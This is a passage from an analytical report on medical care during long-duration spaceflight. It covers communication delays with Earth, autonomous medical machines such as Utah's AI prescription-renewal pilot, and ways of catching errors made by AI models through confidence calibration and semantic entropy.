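
The three emergency doctors whom Garcia-Gomez consulted judged that between 31 and 42 of the 100 conditions on his list need attention within 15 minutes, which puts them in the top row. The others can wait longer, but not always long enough for a 50-minute exchange.

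A crew may also need to manage a slow illness alone. *Evidence Supporting the Management of Medical Conditions During Long-Duration Spaceflight* (Tran, Pollock and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team working for the Canadian Space Agency chose ten conditions for which crews most need medical autonomy. Besides a short time window for treatment, the team considered how often the crew would have to communicate with Earth and how much data they would have to send. The list includes slipped discs and kidney stones as well as stroke and sepsis.

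In a cardiac arrest, the crew faces one urgent decision that it can reverse and one that it can't. In their guideline on resuscitation in space, Hinkelbein and colleagues point out that successful attempts often restart the heart in under 15 minutes, while a reply from Earth would take 6 to 46 minutes. They conclude that advice is very unlikely to help in the first phase, and that a Mars crew should seek it only if someone isn't needed for the treatment. A reply could arrive in time at Mars's closest approach, when the delay is six minutes, but that figure excludes the time doctors need to think, and the crew could at first report little more than that the patient had collapsed.

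Starting chest compressions is easy to reverse, but stopping them is final, so a second opinion is most desirable before stopping. Hinkelbein and colleagues recommend that the most medically qualified crew member consult Earth first, and decide alone only if the link is down or the reply would take too long. The crew can't simply continue until an answer comes, because even fit, trained rescuers give noticeably worse compressions within minutes, and a hopeless attempt uses up drugs and equipment that others may need. If the crew agreed before launch on when to stop, they wouldn't have to work this out while treating a dying crewmate.

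### A chest injury with and without onboard help

Russell and colleagues describe a hypothetical accident in which failing exercise equipment hits an astronaut in the chest. In the first version, the ship has a decision support system. The astronaut reports pain on the left side. The software detects a fast heart rate and checks the medical records, which suggest a low risk of heart disease. It then guides the medical officer through taking vital signs and an electrocardiogram, and alerts mission control to expect medical data.

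The most probable diagnosis is a bruise, but the risk of a heart problem is still above the acceptable limit, so the software recommends a blood test for heart damage. It also suggests a cold pack and naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The test is normal, and the software advises against repeating it, to save supplies.

Thirty minutes later the astronaut is short of breath and their blood oxygen has fallen. The software recommends oxygen and an ultrasound scan of the lungs. The left lung isn't sliding against the chest wall, which suggests it has collapsed. The astronaut's vital signs have improved, so the software tells the medical officer to wait for advice from Earth and, in the meantime, to practise putting in a needle and a drain. A trauma team on Earth reviews the images and recommends 48 hours of pure oxygen with repeated scans. Two days later the lung has recovered without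 anyone using the needle.

The second version has no such software. The medical officer looks for a suitable protocol, records a message for Earth and reads through the patient's records, and may miss some of the tests. The doctors on Earth may have to ask for those tests before they can give much advice. Their reply takes between 45 minutes and several hours, and by then the patient is struggling to breathe. The medical officer has to break off treatment to decide whether to follow the advice, the protocol or parts of both, and a slow or wrong decision could be fatal.

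The software makes most of its difference before doctors on Earth reply, by getting the patient onto oxygen quickly and sending the doctors what they need in the first message. Waiting is then reasonable because the patient is stable. If blood pressure had been falling, the same scan would have been a reason to use the needle at once.

Russell and colleagues wrote the scenario to illustrate their proposal, and in it the software makes no mistakes. One could even question the naproxen, since it can make bleeding worse and the crew gave it before anyone had looked for bleeding in the chest. A printed card telling the crew to give oxygen and scan the lungs of anyone who becomes breathless after a chest injury might also provide some of the benefit.

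In the same paper's preliminary simulation of a 26-month mission, the crew's skill at solving problems and making decisions affected outcomes more than their skill at carrying out procedures. Raising both skills from the level of a basic emergency technician to that of an experienced physician cut deaths by at least 34%. But the simulation doesn't show that software could raise a crew's skill that far, and its method had not been peer reviewed.

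### Guiding someone's hands over a delay

If the astronaut had needed a drain, a surgeon on Earth might have tried to talk the medical officer through it. Several experiments have measured how delay affects this kind of guidance, and even a short delay can impair it. In *Impact of time delay on simulated operative video telementoring*, Kamine, Smith and Fernandez (2022) had surgical mentors guide people by video through a task that involved removing small pieces. With a delay of 750 milliseconds, the operators removed an average of 1.6 pieces, compared with 3.0 in real time. The mentors also found guiding with the delay more mentally demanding.

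Simple tasks tolerate more delay. According to Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, Hurst and colleagues found in 2015 that an expert could still guide beginners to ultrasound images good enough for diagnosis with a one-way delay of 2.5 seconds. They warned that longer delays could make guidance less effective, especially in complex procedures.

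Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, randomly assigned eight students with no experience stitching wounds to learn suturing from a surgeon by video, either almost in real time or with a four-second delay. Five stitches took an average of 791 seconds without the delay and 1,471 with it. The gap narrowed as the students improved, and by the fifth stitch it was no longer statistically significant. The surgeon rated the delayed sessions as much more frustrating (85 out of 100, compared with 44). Independent raters scored the work at 6.0 out of 8 without the delay and 4.6 with it. This difference wasn't significant either, but with four students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in quality.

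The longest delays in these experiments were closer to those of Mars. Kamine, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Long round-trip time delay effects on performance of a simulated appendectomy task*, asked 12 emergency physicians to remove an appendix on a virtual reality simulator. Half had a surgeon beside them, and half exchanged text messages with a surgeon over a 210-second delay. The remote group was slower and made more unnecessary movements. Seven months later, both groups operated with a 240-second delay and no longer differed significantly. However, critical errors occurred in 50% of the remote group's operations and 20% of the other group's. With so few operations, that difference could be due to chance, but it is still a concern.

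Even 240 seconds is shorter than the shortest time a signal takes to travel to Mars and back, and emergency physicians know far more than a typical medical officer. The experiments measured speed, technique and workload, but to apply the waiting rule, a crew would need to know how much more often it would choose the right treatment after waiting for advice.

### Putting the whole case in one message

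Karasinski and colleagues heard from researchers and from volunteers in simulated missions that delay does the most damage when people need to go back and forth under time pressure. A crew should therefore send everything the doctors are likely to ask for in the first message: what happened and when, the findings and how they have changed, the treatment so far, the drugs left on board, and what the crew plans to do next. Russell and colleagues propose that the onboard software choose the most informative next question as it takes the patient's history. Much of the questioning could then be done before the crew sends the message.

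In *Challenges in Communications for Exploration Class Missions*, Muller, Stratton and colleagues estimate how long it would take to send medical files from Mars, assuming today's radio equipment with a tenth of its capacity for medical use.

| File | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram image | 24.5 kilobytes | Under a second |
| Text messages | 439 kilobytes | 11 seconds |
| Ultrasound still | 952 kilobytes | 24 seconds |
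| Photograph | 3.1 megabytes | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Six-second ultrasound clip | 3.4 megabytes | 1 minute 27 seconds |
| One hour of high-definition video | 1.4 gigabytes | About 10 hours |

A message with the text, an electrocardiogram, a photograph and four ultrasound clips would take a little over seven minutes to send, plus the signal's travel time. The crew in the chest-injury scenario could therefore send its scans if someone or something on board picked out the right few seconds. The estimates are preliminary and ignore compression and error correction. Muller and colleagues warn that a decision that relies on Earth could take hours once processing and expert review are included.

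Conditional questions can reduce the number of exchanges. The crew might report that they will use the needle if blood pressure falls below a certain level, and ask whether they should put in a drain if the lung has not expanded by six o'clock. The doctors can approve or correct the plan for each case in a single reply. The crew can't ask about every combination of events, because three yes-or-no uncertainties give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Software could help by listing the few developments most likely to occur before the reply arrives.

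People need practice at communicating with a delay. San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* describes an exercise in which two students played an astronaut and an engineer dealing with a life-support failure. Messages took five minutes each way, and the replies became confused. This research led to rules that help people keep track of the topic and order of messages. Mosier and Fischer later tested such rules in simulated missions. Karasinski and colleagues report that trained crew members rated their exchanges with mission control about as highly on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crews rated the delayed days considerably lower. However, these were the crews' own ratings, and mission control complained that crews followed procedures poorly.

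Messages between teams can also fail to reach the right person. In simulated missions studied by Tanaka and colleagues, four in five messages reached the right person when communication was not delayed, but only one in five did when it was delayed by 180 seconds.

When there is no emergency, a crew member can hold several conversation threads at once, answering one while waiting for a reply in another. This technique, called space braiding, let a therapist on the ground give psychological therapy despite a five-minute one-way delay, according to ESA's *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit*.

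### Advice that arrives late

Late advice is based on the patient's condition when the crew sent the question. In the chest-injury scenario, a cardiologist on Earth looks at the electrocardiogram and agrees with the plan to use a cold pack and a painkiller. Suppose the electrocardiogram left the ship ten minutes after the accident, the signal took 20 minutes each way and the doctors needed ten minutes to respond. Their approval would reach the crew an hour after the accident. If the blood test result came at 20 minutes, the patient would become breathless at about 50 minutes, and the approval would arrive about ten minutes after the crew discovered the emergency.

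Crews in NASA's simulated missions ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task, according to Karasinski and colleagues. That is understandable, but part of an old message may still be useful. The cardiologist's reading of the electrocardiogram would still be evidence against a heart attack, although the treatment plan no longer fitted the patient.

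The software could timestamp every finding and show what has changed since the doctors' information was current. If nothing relevant has changed, the crew can follow the advice as given. If the patient has changed in a way the doctors anticipated, the crew can follow the part of the reply that covers that change. Otherwise, the crew should treat the reply as evidence about the diagnosis and work out the treatment again from the patient's current condition.

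The wording of delayed advice also affects safety. An instruction to give another five milligrams of a drug is dangerous if the crew has already given that dose while waiting. It is safer to limit the total, such as to no more than ten milligrams by six o'clock, because that instruction still makes sense whatever the crew has already done.

### When the reply takes years

With a delay of 8.5 years, nearly all advice about an individual comes too late for that person. The exceptions would be very slow illnesses that the crew had little idea how to treat. If advice raised the chance of choosing the right treatment from 20% to 90%, it would be worth 7 units, and waiting could make sense if the illness took more than about 12 years to do as much harm as a wrong choice. Gradual loss of sight might be one example. This is only a calculation, since nobody has faced such a decision.

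The reply could do more for later patients. If it raised accuracy from 80% to 92% for ten future patients with the same illness, it would be worth 12 units in total, even if it did nothing for the current patient. A crew this far away should therefore treat the patient as well as it can and ask Earth how to treat the condition in general with the drugs and equipment on board. The crew should also report how the case ended, which it will know long before the answer arrives.

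In permanent isolation no reply will come, but the crew may still have reason to wait for a blood test or for the illness to become clearer, and the same rule applies. If examining the patient again in an hour would raise the chance of the right treatment from 80% to 92%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay harms the patient by less than 1.2 units.

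## Which treatments can already run without a clinician?

Some machines already diagnose or treat patients autonomously, without a clinician's approval. A defibrillator in a railway station determines whether a person's heart needs a shock, and an insulin pump can change its wearer's dose while they sleep. The people using these machines may have no medical training. Regulators and doctors accepted each machine for different reasons, many of which depend on help being nearby.

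### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator is meant for someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally. A bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device records the heart's electrical activity through them. Its software then checks whether a shock could help. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers without pumping, and a shock may restore a normal beat. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity. On many models, the bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock, but the button has no effect if the software has found no shockable rhythm.

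Under the American Heart Association's performance goals, the software should recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation. It should withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that a shock can't help. The goals are stricter about false shocks, even though a patient in fibrillation will die without treatment and has little to lose, because a shock can stop a healthy heart and a useless one interrupts chest compressions. The device also rechecks the rhythm about every two minutes, which gives it another chance to catch a case it missed.

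The bystander makes part of the diagnosis by using the defibrillator only on someone who has collapsed. If people attached defibrillators to 1,000 healthy passers-by, a device that only just met the goal would wrongly advise about ten shocks, but this check means that almost never happens. A Mars crew could recognize a collapse as well as anyone. They would have more trouble after a successful shock, when a patient on Earth would go to a hospital that can look for a blocked artery and open it.

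### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and slowly cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for this damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no doctor has to read them. The program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

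In the 2018 trial that led to the authorisation, the program detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes had more than mild disease, a program with these scores would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people who didn't have it, so almost half of its referrals would be false alarms.

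Those errors are tolerable because the disease usually develops over years. Someone the program misses will probably have another test before losing much sight, and someone it refers by mistake spends an afternoon on an unnecessary appointment. A crew without an eye specialist could run the program and send the photographs to Earth, but the program doesn't treat the disease, so the result would be of little use unless the ship carried a treatment.

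### How an insulin controller works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump through a closed-loop controller, a program that measures a bodily variable and adjusts treatment to keep it in range. The loop repeats about every five minutes:

1. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, which lags several minutes behind the blood.
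2. The controller uses recent readings, and the insulin it has already given, to predict where glucose is heading.
3. It compares the prediction with the target and works out a change in dose.
4. It checks the new dose against fixed limits, and the pump delivers it.
5. The next readings show how the body has responded, and the controller corrects the dose again.

The hardest part is the delay between giving insulin and seeing its full effect, which can take an hour or more. The controller therefore has to keep count of insulin that is still working. In a simplified form, the correction dose is

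$$u = \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{S} - I$$

where $G$ is the current glucose level, $S$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers it and $I$ is the insulin still active from earlier doses. Suppose glucose is 12 millimoles per litre, the target is 6, one unit lowers glucose by 2 and one unit is still active. The controller would give 2 units. If it ignored active insulin, it would give 3 units and then another 3 five minutes later, because glucose would hardly have begun to fall. Six readings would add up to 18 units, enough to lower glucose by 36 in a person who started at 12. That would probably kill them.

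The controller can't remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. If glucose is falling too far, it can only stop the pump and sound an alarm, and the wearer has to eat sugar. Designers therefore cap the dose and make the software quick to stop delivery. A few hours of high glucose usually do less harm than a severe low, which can cause unconsciousness. Most systems also require the wearer to enter meals, since food raises glucose faster than the insulin can act.

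Randomised trials have found that people with type 1 diabetes spend more of the day in the target glucose range with automated insulin delivery than with a sensor and a pump they adjust themselves. The people in those trials had training and a clinic to call. Most wearers also know how to manage without the automation, so if the sensor fails, the pump can return to a preset rate and the wearer can make any further adjustments. Of all the machines discussed here, this one would be least affected by a long voyage, as long as supplies lasted. A 900-day mission would use 90 sensors if each lasted ten days.

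### Sedation, and a machine that nobody bought

Sedation is harder to automate because too much of the drug can stop a patient's breathing within minutes. In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave the sedative propofol during examinations of the bowel and stomach. A clinician set the dose. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart activity and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It could slow or stop the drug by itself if the patient responded too slowly or their oxygen fell.

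The approval for Sedasys, a sedation machine, covered only light to moderate sedation in fairly healthy adults, and it required someone trained in anaesthesia to be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because sales were poor. Anaesthetists had opposed it, and hospitals that still needed an anaesthetist nearby had less reason to pay for it.

A crew without an anaesthetist would have far more use for such a machine but would also be in more danger when it reached its limits. Stopping the drug doesn't open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient. In research on full anaesthesia, closed-loop controllers have raised and lowered propofol doses according to brain activity and have often held the target more steadily than people did, but with an anaesthetist in the room ready to take over.

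### Bleeding and the compensatory reserve

A machine that treats blood loss needs a signal that changes early enough to be useful. Blood pressure often changes too late, because the body maintains it by narrowing blood vessels and making the heart work harder. When the body can no longer compensate, pressure can collapse suddenly. Schlotman, Lehnhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the gap between military prolonged field care monitoring and exploration spaceflight*, describe a measurement that estimates how much capacity to compensate remains.

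A light sensor that clips to a finger records the shape of each pulse wave. Part of that shape comes from blood leaving the heart and part from the wave reflected back by the vessels, so it shows the combined effect of most of the ways the body compensates for blood loss. Software compares the wave with a library recorded from more than 200 healthy volunteers as researchers lowered the air pressure in a chamber around their lower bodies. The lower pressure draws blood towards the legs, much as bleeding draws it away from the heart. The closest match gives a reading between 100% (full reserve) and 0% (the point of collapse).

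The developers also tested the measure on 20 healthy volunteers who had about a fifth of their blood drawn under controlled conditions. The measure's specificity was 0.76, compared with 0.17 to 0.53 for the blood pressure measures and 0.02 for heart rate. One volunteer had used about 70% of their reserve after losing roughly 1,200 millilitres, while another had used about 30% after losing 1,400, so a rule based on the amount of blood lost would have ranked them in the wrong order.

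This is a clear improvement on ordinary vital signs, although a specificity of 0.76 means false alarms in about a quarter of negative cases. Several of the review's authors also helped develop the measure. The volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 55, and lying down on Earth. Weightlessness moves fluid towards the head, so an astronaut's pulse wave might not match anything in the library well.

Schlotman and colleagues suggest using the reading to decide how much fluid or blood a patient needs. In baboons that had lost blood, the oxygen reaching the tissues rose in a straight line with the reserve:

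$$\text{oxygen delivery} = 0.08 \times \text{reserve (\%)} + 5.3$$

in millilitres per kilogram per minute. At zero reserve, delivery is 5.3, the level at which shock sets in. Raising the reserve from 20% to 50% would raise delivery from 6.9 to 9.3. A controller could in principle give just enough fluid to hold a chosen reserve and save the rest for the next patient.

The reading doesn't show why the reserve is low. When 12 men were heated to a body temperature of 38.2°C, their average reading fell from 92% to 43% before they had lost any blood from the upper body. They were closer to collapse, as the reading indicated, but they needed cooling. If a patient is bleeding internally, a controller that keeps replacing lost fluid could improve the readings while the bleeding continues. At 100 millilitres a minute, it would use three litres in half an hour. Researchers have tested automated fluid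 control largely in animals and simulations, and automated control of blood-pressure drugs during operations with an anaesthetist present. In both uses, a person still has to find and treat the cause.

### Surgery on pig tissue

Stopping internal bleeding may require surgery, which no machine can yet perform alone on a person. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal without a surgeon controlling its instruments. It clipped the duct and the artery, then cut each one between the clips. The robot had learned these steps from recordings of surgeons, and it could correct some of its own mistakes as it worked.

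The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot's mistakes couldn't harm a patient. The experiment is impressive as robotics because soft tissue differs between animals and changes shape when touched. But an operation on a crew member would also need anaesthesia, a way into the abdomen and a response to unexpected bleeding.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

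The machines above respond to a bodily signal or a picture. In Utah, a program from the company Doctronic uses a conversation to make a decision that normally belongs to a doctor. It renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs. By August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported 191, which is consistent with the removal of one drug mentioned in the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*.

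The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The program checks the prescription against a national database, then asks how well the drug is working and whether the patient has any side effects, allergies, other medicines or recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

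The agreement reduces human review in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it is sent. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The list covers 192 drugs, so the first 250 patients average only 1.3 per drug, although some people renew several. The list includes drugs that can cause harm, and it originally included apixaban, the blood thinner that a cargo ship took to the astronaut with the suspected clot.

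Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The state's data sheet, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, says that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second physician then looked at those disputed cases. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The figures of 91% and 97% therefore describe the same cases, and for every 100 requests they work out like this:

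| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 65.5 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 4.3 |
| Neither physician approved | 2.2 |
| Program escalated, physician agreed | 19.3 |
| Program escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 8.7 |

The 91% figure better indicates how often a single doctor would have accepted the program's recommendation. The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked renewals that the first physician had approved. If escalations are included, the first physician agreed with the program about 85% of the time. That may not be a bad result, since reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's slides.

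Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the program had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the program didn't ask in the right way, the physician and the program could agree on an unsafe renewal. The Navy's corpsmen and their diagnostic program shared errors for the same reason. Doctronic's evidence from before the pilot was even weaker for this purpose, because it came from urgent-care visits, not renewals of long-term drugs. In that company study of 500 visits, the program's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases.

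### The licensing board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. They also argued that patients who skip this step may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

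The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still checking every renewal before it went out, so patients were getting the normal standard of care. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was objecting to the pilot's later stages. The state also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it has since set up a joint working group with the board.

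About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the program. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The state later began an independent evaluation, which answers one of Stanford Law School's criticisms. The pilot was still in its first stage in August.

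Utah has since gone further. In October it announced three more clinical pilots along with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported. One of them, from Nolla Health, lets a program write first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it covers eight drugs, all applied to the skin, and that a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. (HealthDay also says that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, where the slides mention one.)

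The newer agreements set pass marks. To move to a stage with less review, Nolla's program must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no case that required immediate escalation, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Another company, Legion, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists how often the program agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% would be too low for either of the other companies' pass marks, and the more generous figure of 97% would still be too low for Legion's.

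In November Utah published a draft law that would define meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a clinician would have to judge the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. The Doctronic pilot meets that standard now but would stop meeting it in its second stage. The draft would still allow systems without meaningful review under a special agreement with the state, but whoever controlled one could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider.

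### What isolation takes away

Each of these machines does a narrow job, and most can measure something that shows whether the job is going well. Limits on the dose or action keep a single mistake small. A person can also take over, though not always immediately.

| Machine | What it can do alone | Who takes over on Earth | On the way to Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Allow or withhold a shock | Ambulance crew, then a hospital | The shock is available, but hospital care isn't |
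| Eye screening | Refer, or advise a later test | Eye specialist | Earth can read the images, but treatment depends on the ship's equipment |
| Insulin controller | Adjust insulin up to a cap | The wearer, with a clinic's help | Works while sensors and insulin last |
| Sedasys | Slow or stop a sedative | Anaesthetist nearby | Nobody can step in unless a crew member has the skills |
| Doctronic | Renew a drug or escalate | Physician or pharmacist | Most difficult cases can wait for Earth, but the drug supply is fixed |

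Isolation first removes the human backup, and how much this matters depends on how long the patient can wait. A sedated patient who stops breathing can't wait 50 minutes for a physician on Earth, but a patient with a few days of tablets left can, so the physician could review the 28% of renewals that the program escalates.

Limiting a machine to simple cases is also harder when patients can't get care elsewhere. Sedasys was for fairly healthy patients, and Doctronic's program can turn away anyone whose case is complicated, because other care exists for them. A ship's crew can build machines with similar limits, but the patients those machines exclude will still need care on board.

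Distance from Earth affects the other two features less. A controller can measure glucose as well near Mars as in Houston until the sensors run out, and a dose cap protects a patient from an overdose anywhere. But the cap doesn't keep the ship's drug supply from running out, and stopping at the cap is safe only if someone else can continue the treatment.

A ship's crew at the nearest star would have to decide escalated renewals themselves. The Utah program also starts from a diagnosis that a human doctor has already made. People born on a ship with no doctor would have no earlier prescription to renew.

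## How can errors be caught when there is no second doctor?

A crew without a doctor has no senior colleague, pharmacist or nurse on the next shift to notice a wrong diagnosis, so it needs other checks. The software can give a confidence estimate with its answers, and a second model can review them. Simple rules can catch dangerous doses, and repeat measurements can catch faulty readings. The crew can also watch whether the patient improves as expected if the diagnosis is right.

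All of these checks let some errors through. Several together protect a patient much better than one does, but only if they don't all miss the same errors.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

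Researchers often measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right (80%), then gives 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right (60%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

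Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions each, then asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
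| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. The two smaller versions of GPT-5 were less well calibrated than the full model, which is a problem for a ship that can run only a small model. Averaged across the models, calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

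Calibration error counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so an error of 0.10 doesn't necessarily mean at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an error of 0.10.

Exam questions may also give too favourable a picture. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested models on a range of general tasks and found them most overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on easy ones. A crew would depend on the software most in hard cases, when its confidence is least reliable.

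In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of missing information. They first added warnings to 500 medical questions, such as a note that the details might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence only from 80.9% to 79.8%. The warnings removed no clinical facts and accuracy barely changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the small drop as a failure.

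The other test, which is more worrying, replaced the correct answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. The option wasn't quite right either, because the questions still contained every clinical detail. This test is closer to what happened when the Navy's program was used on a sailor with a bleeding ulcer, a disease that wasn't on its list.

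GPT-5's stated confidence was a better warning than its choice of answer. It was wrong with high confidence (above 80%) on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Withholding every answer with a confidence of 80% or lower would have stopped about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. But GPT-5's average confidence on the ordinary questions was only 81%, so this cut-off would probably have withheld many correct answers too.

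Models that read images have a similar problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that every open model in its tests was overconfident on questions about medical images, and that larger models were no better. Training may help. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best unmodified model scored 5.7% at recognising when a diagnosis from hospital records was uncertain, while models trained to do this scored 59 to 66%.

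Even perfect calibration is not enough to catch errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the crew can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. To reveal errors, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Asking the same question fifteen times

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree can give a more informative signal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. When the identical question is repeated, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

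Two answers can also differ in wording and mean the same thing, so the method compares meanings. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time. For a simpler measure that ignores meaning, the figure was 69%.

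Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tried the method on 706 questions about medical images. They asked the model each question 15 times and withheld its answer if the entropy was above 0.3. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 51.7% | 54.8% |
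| Wrong answers withheld | 262 of 341 | 138 of 319 |
| Correct answers withheld | 110 of 365 | 69 of 387 |
| Accuracy on the remaining questions | 76.3% | 63.8% |

The filter caught 77% of GPT-4o's errors but left more than half of the questions unanswered. It caught only 43% of the errors made by the newer GPT-4.1, which repeated its answers more consistently whether they were right or wrong. On questions about abnormalities in the image, which a crew would most need answered, the filter let through 31 of GPT-4.1's 125 answers. Only three of the 31 (9.7%) were right, a lower rate than the 12.8% the model scored without the filter.

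The cut-off of 0.3 is also more lenient than it sounds. If a model gives one diagnosis nine times and another six times, the entropy is 0.29 and the answer passes. The looser cut-off of 0.6, which Wienholt and colleagues also tried, can reject an answer only if the 15 answers have at least five different meanings. Developers would need to set the cut-off separately for each model and each kind of question, and for a yes-or-no question it would have to be below 0.3.

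Speed may be a problem too. The same model generates the 15 answers and makes up to 210 comparisons of their meaning. A data centre can run these calls in parallel and finish in about six seconds. If a ship's computer had to make all 225 calls one after another, at three seconds each, it would need more than 11 minutes, which is acceptable for an earache but too slow for an emergency.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. A model that has learned a mistake gives the same wrong answer 15 times and gets a score of zero, the best possible. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports this pattern on questions meant to expose rigid clinical reasoning. Agreement between repeated answers suggested far higher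 accuracy than the leading models achieved, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

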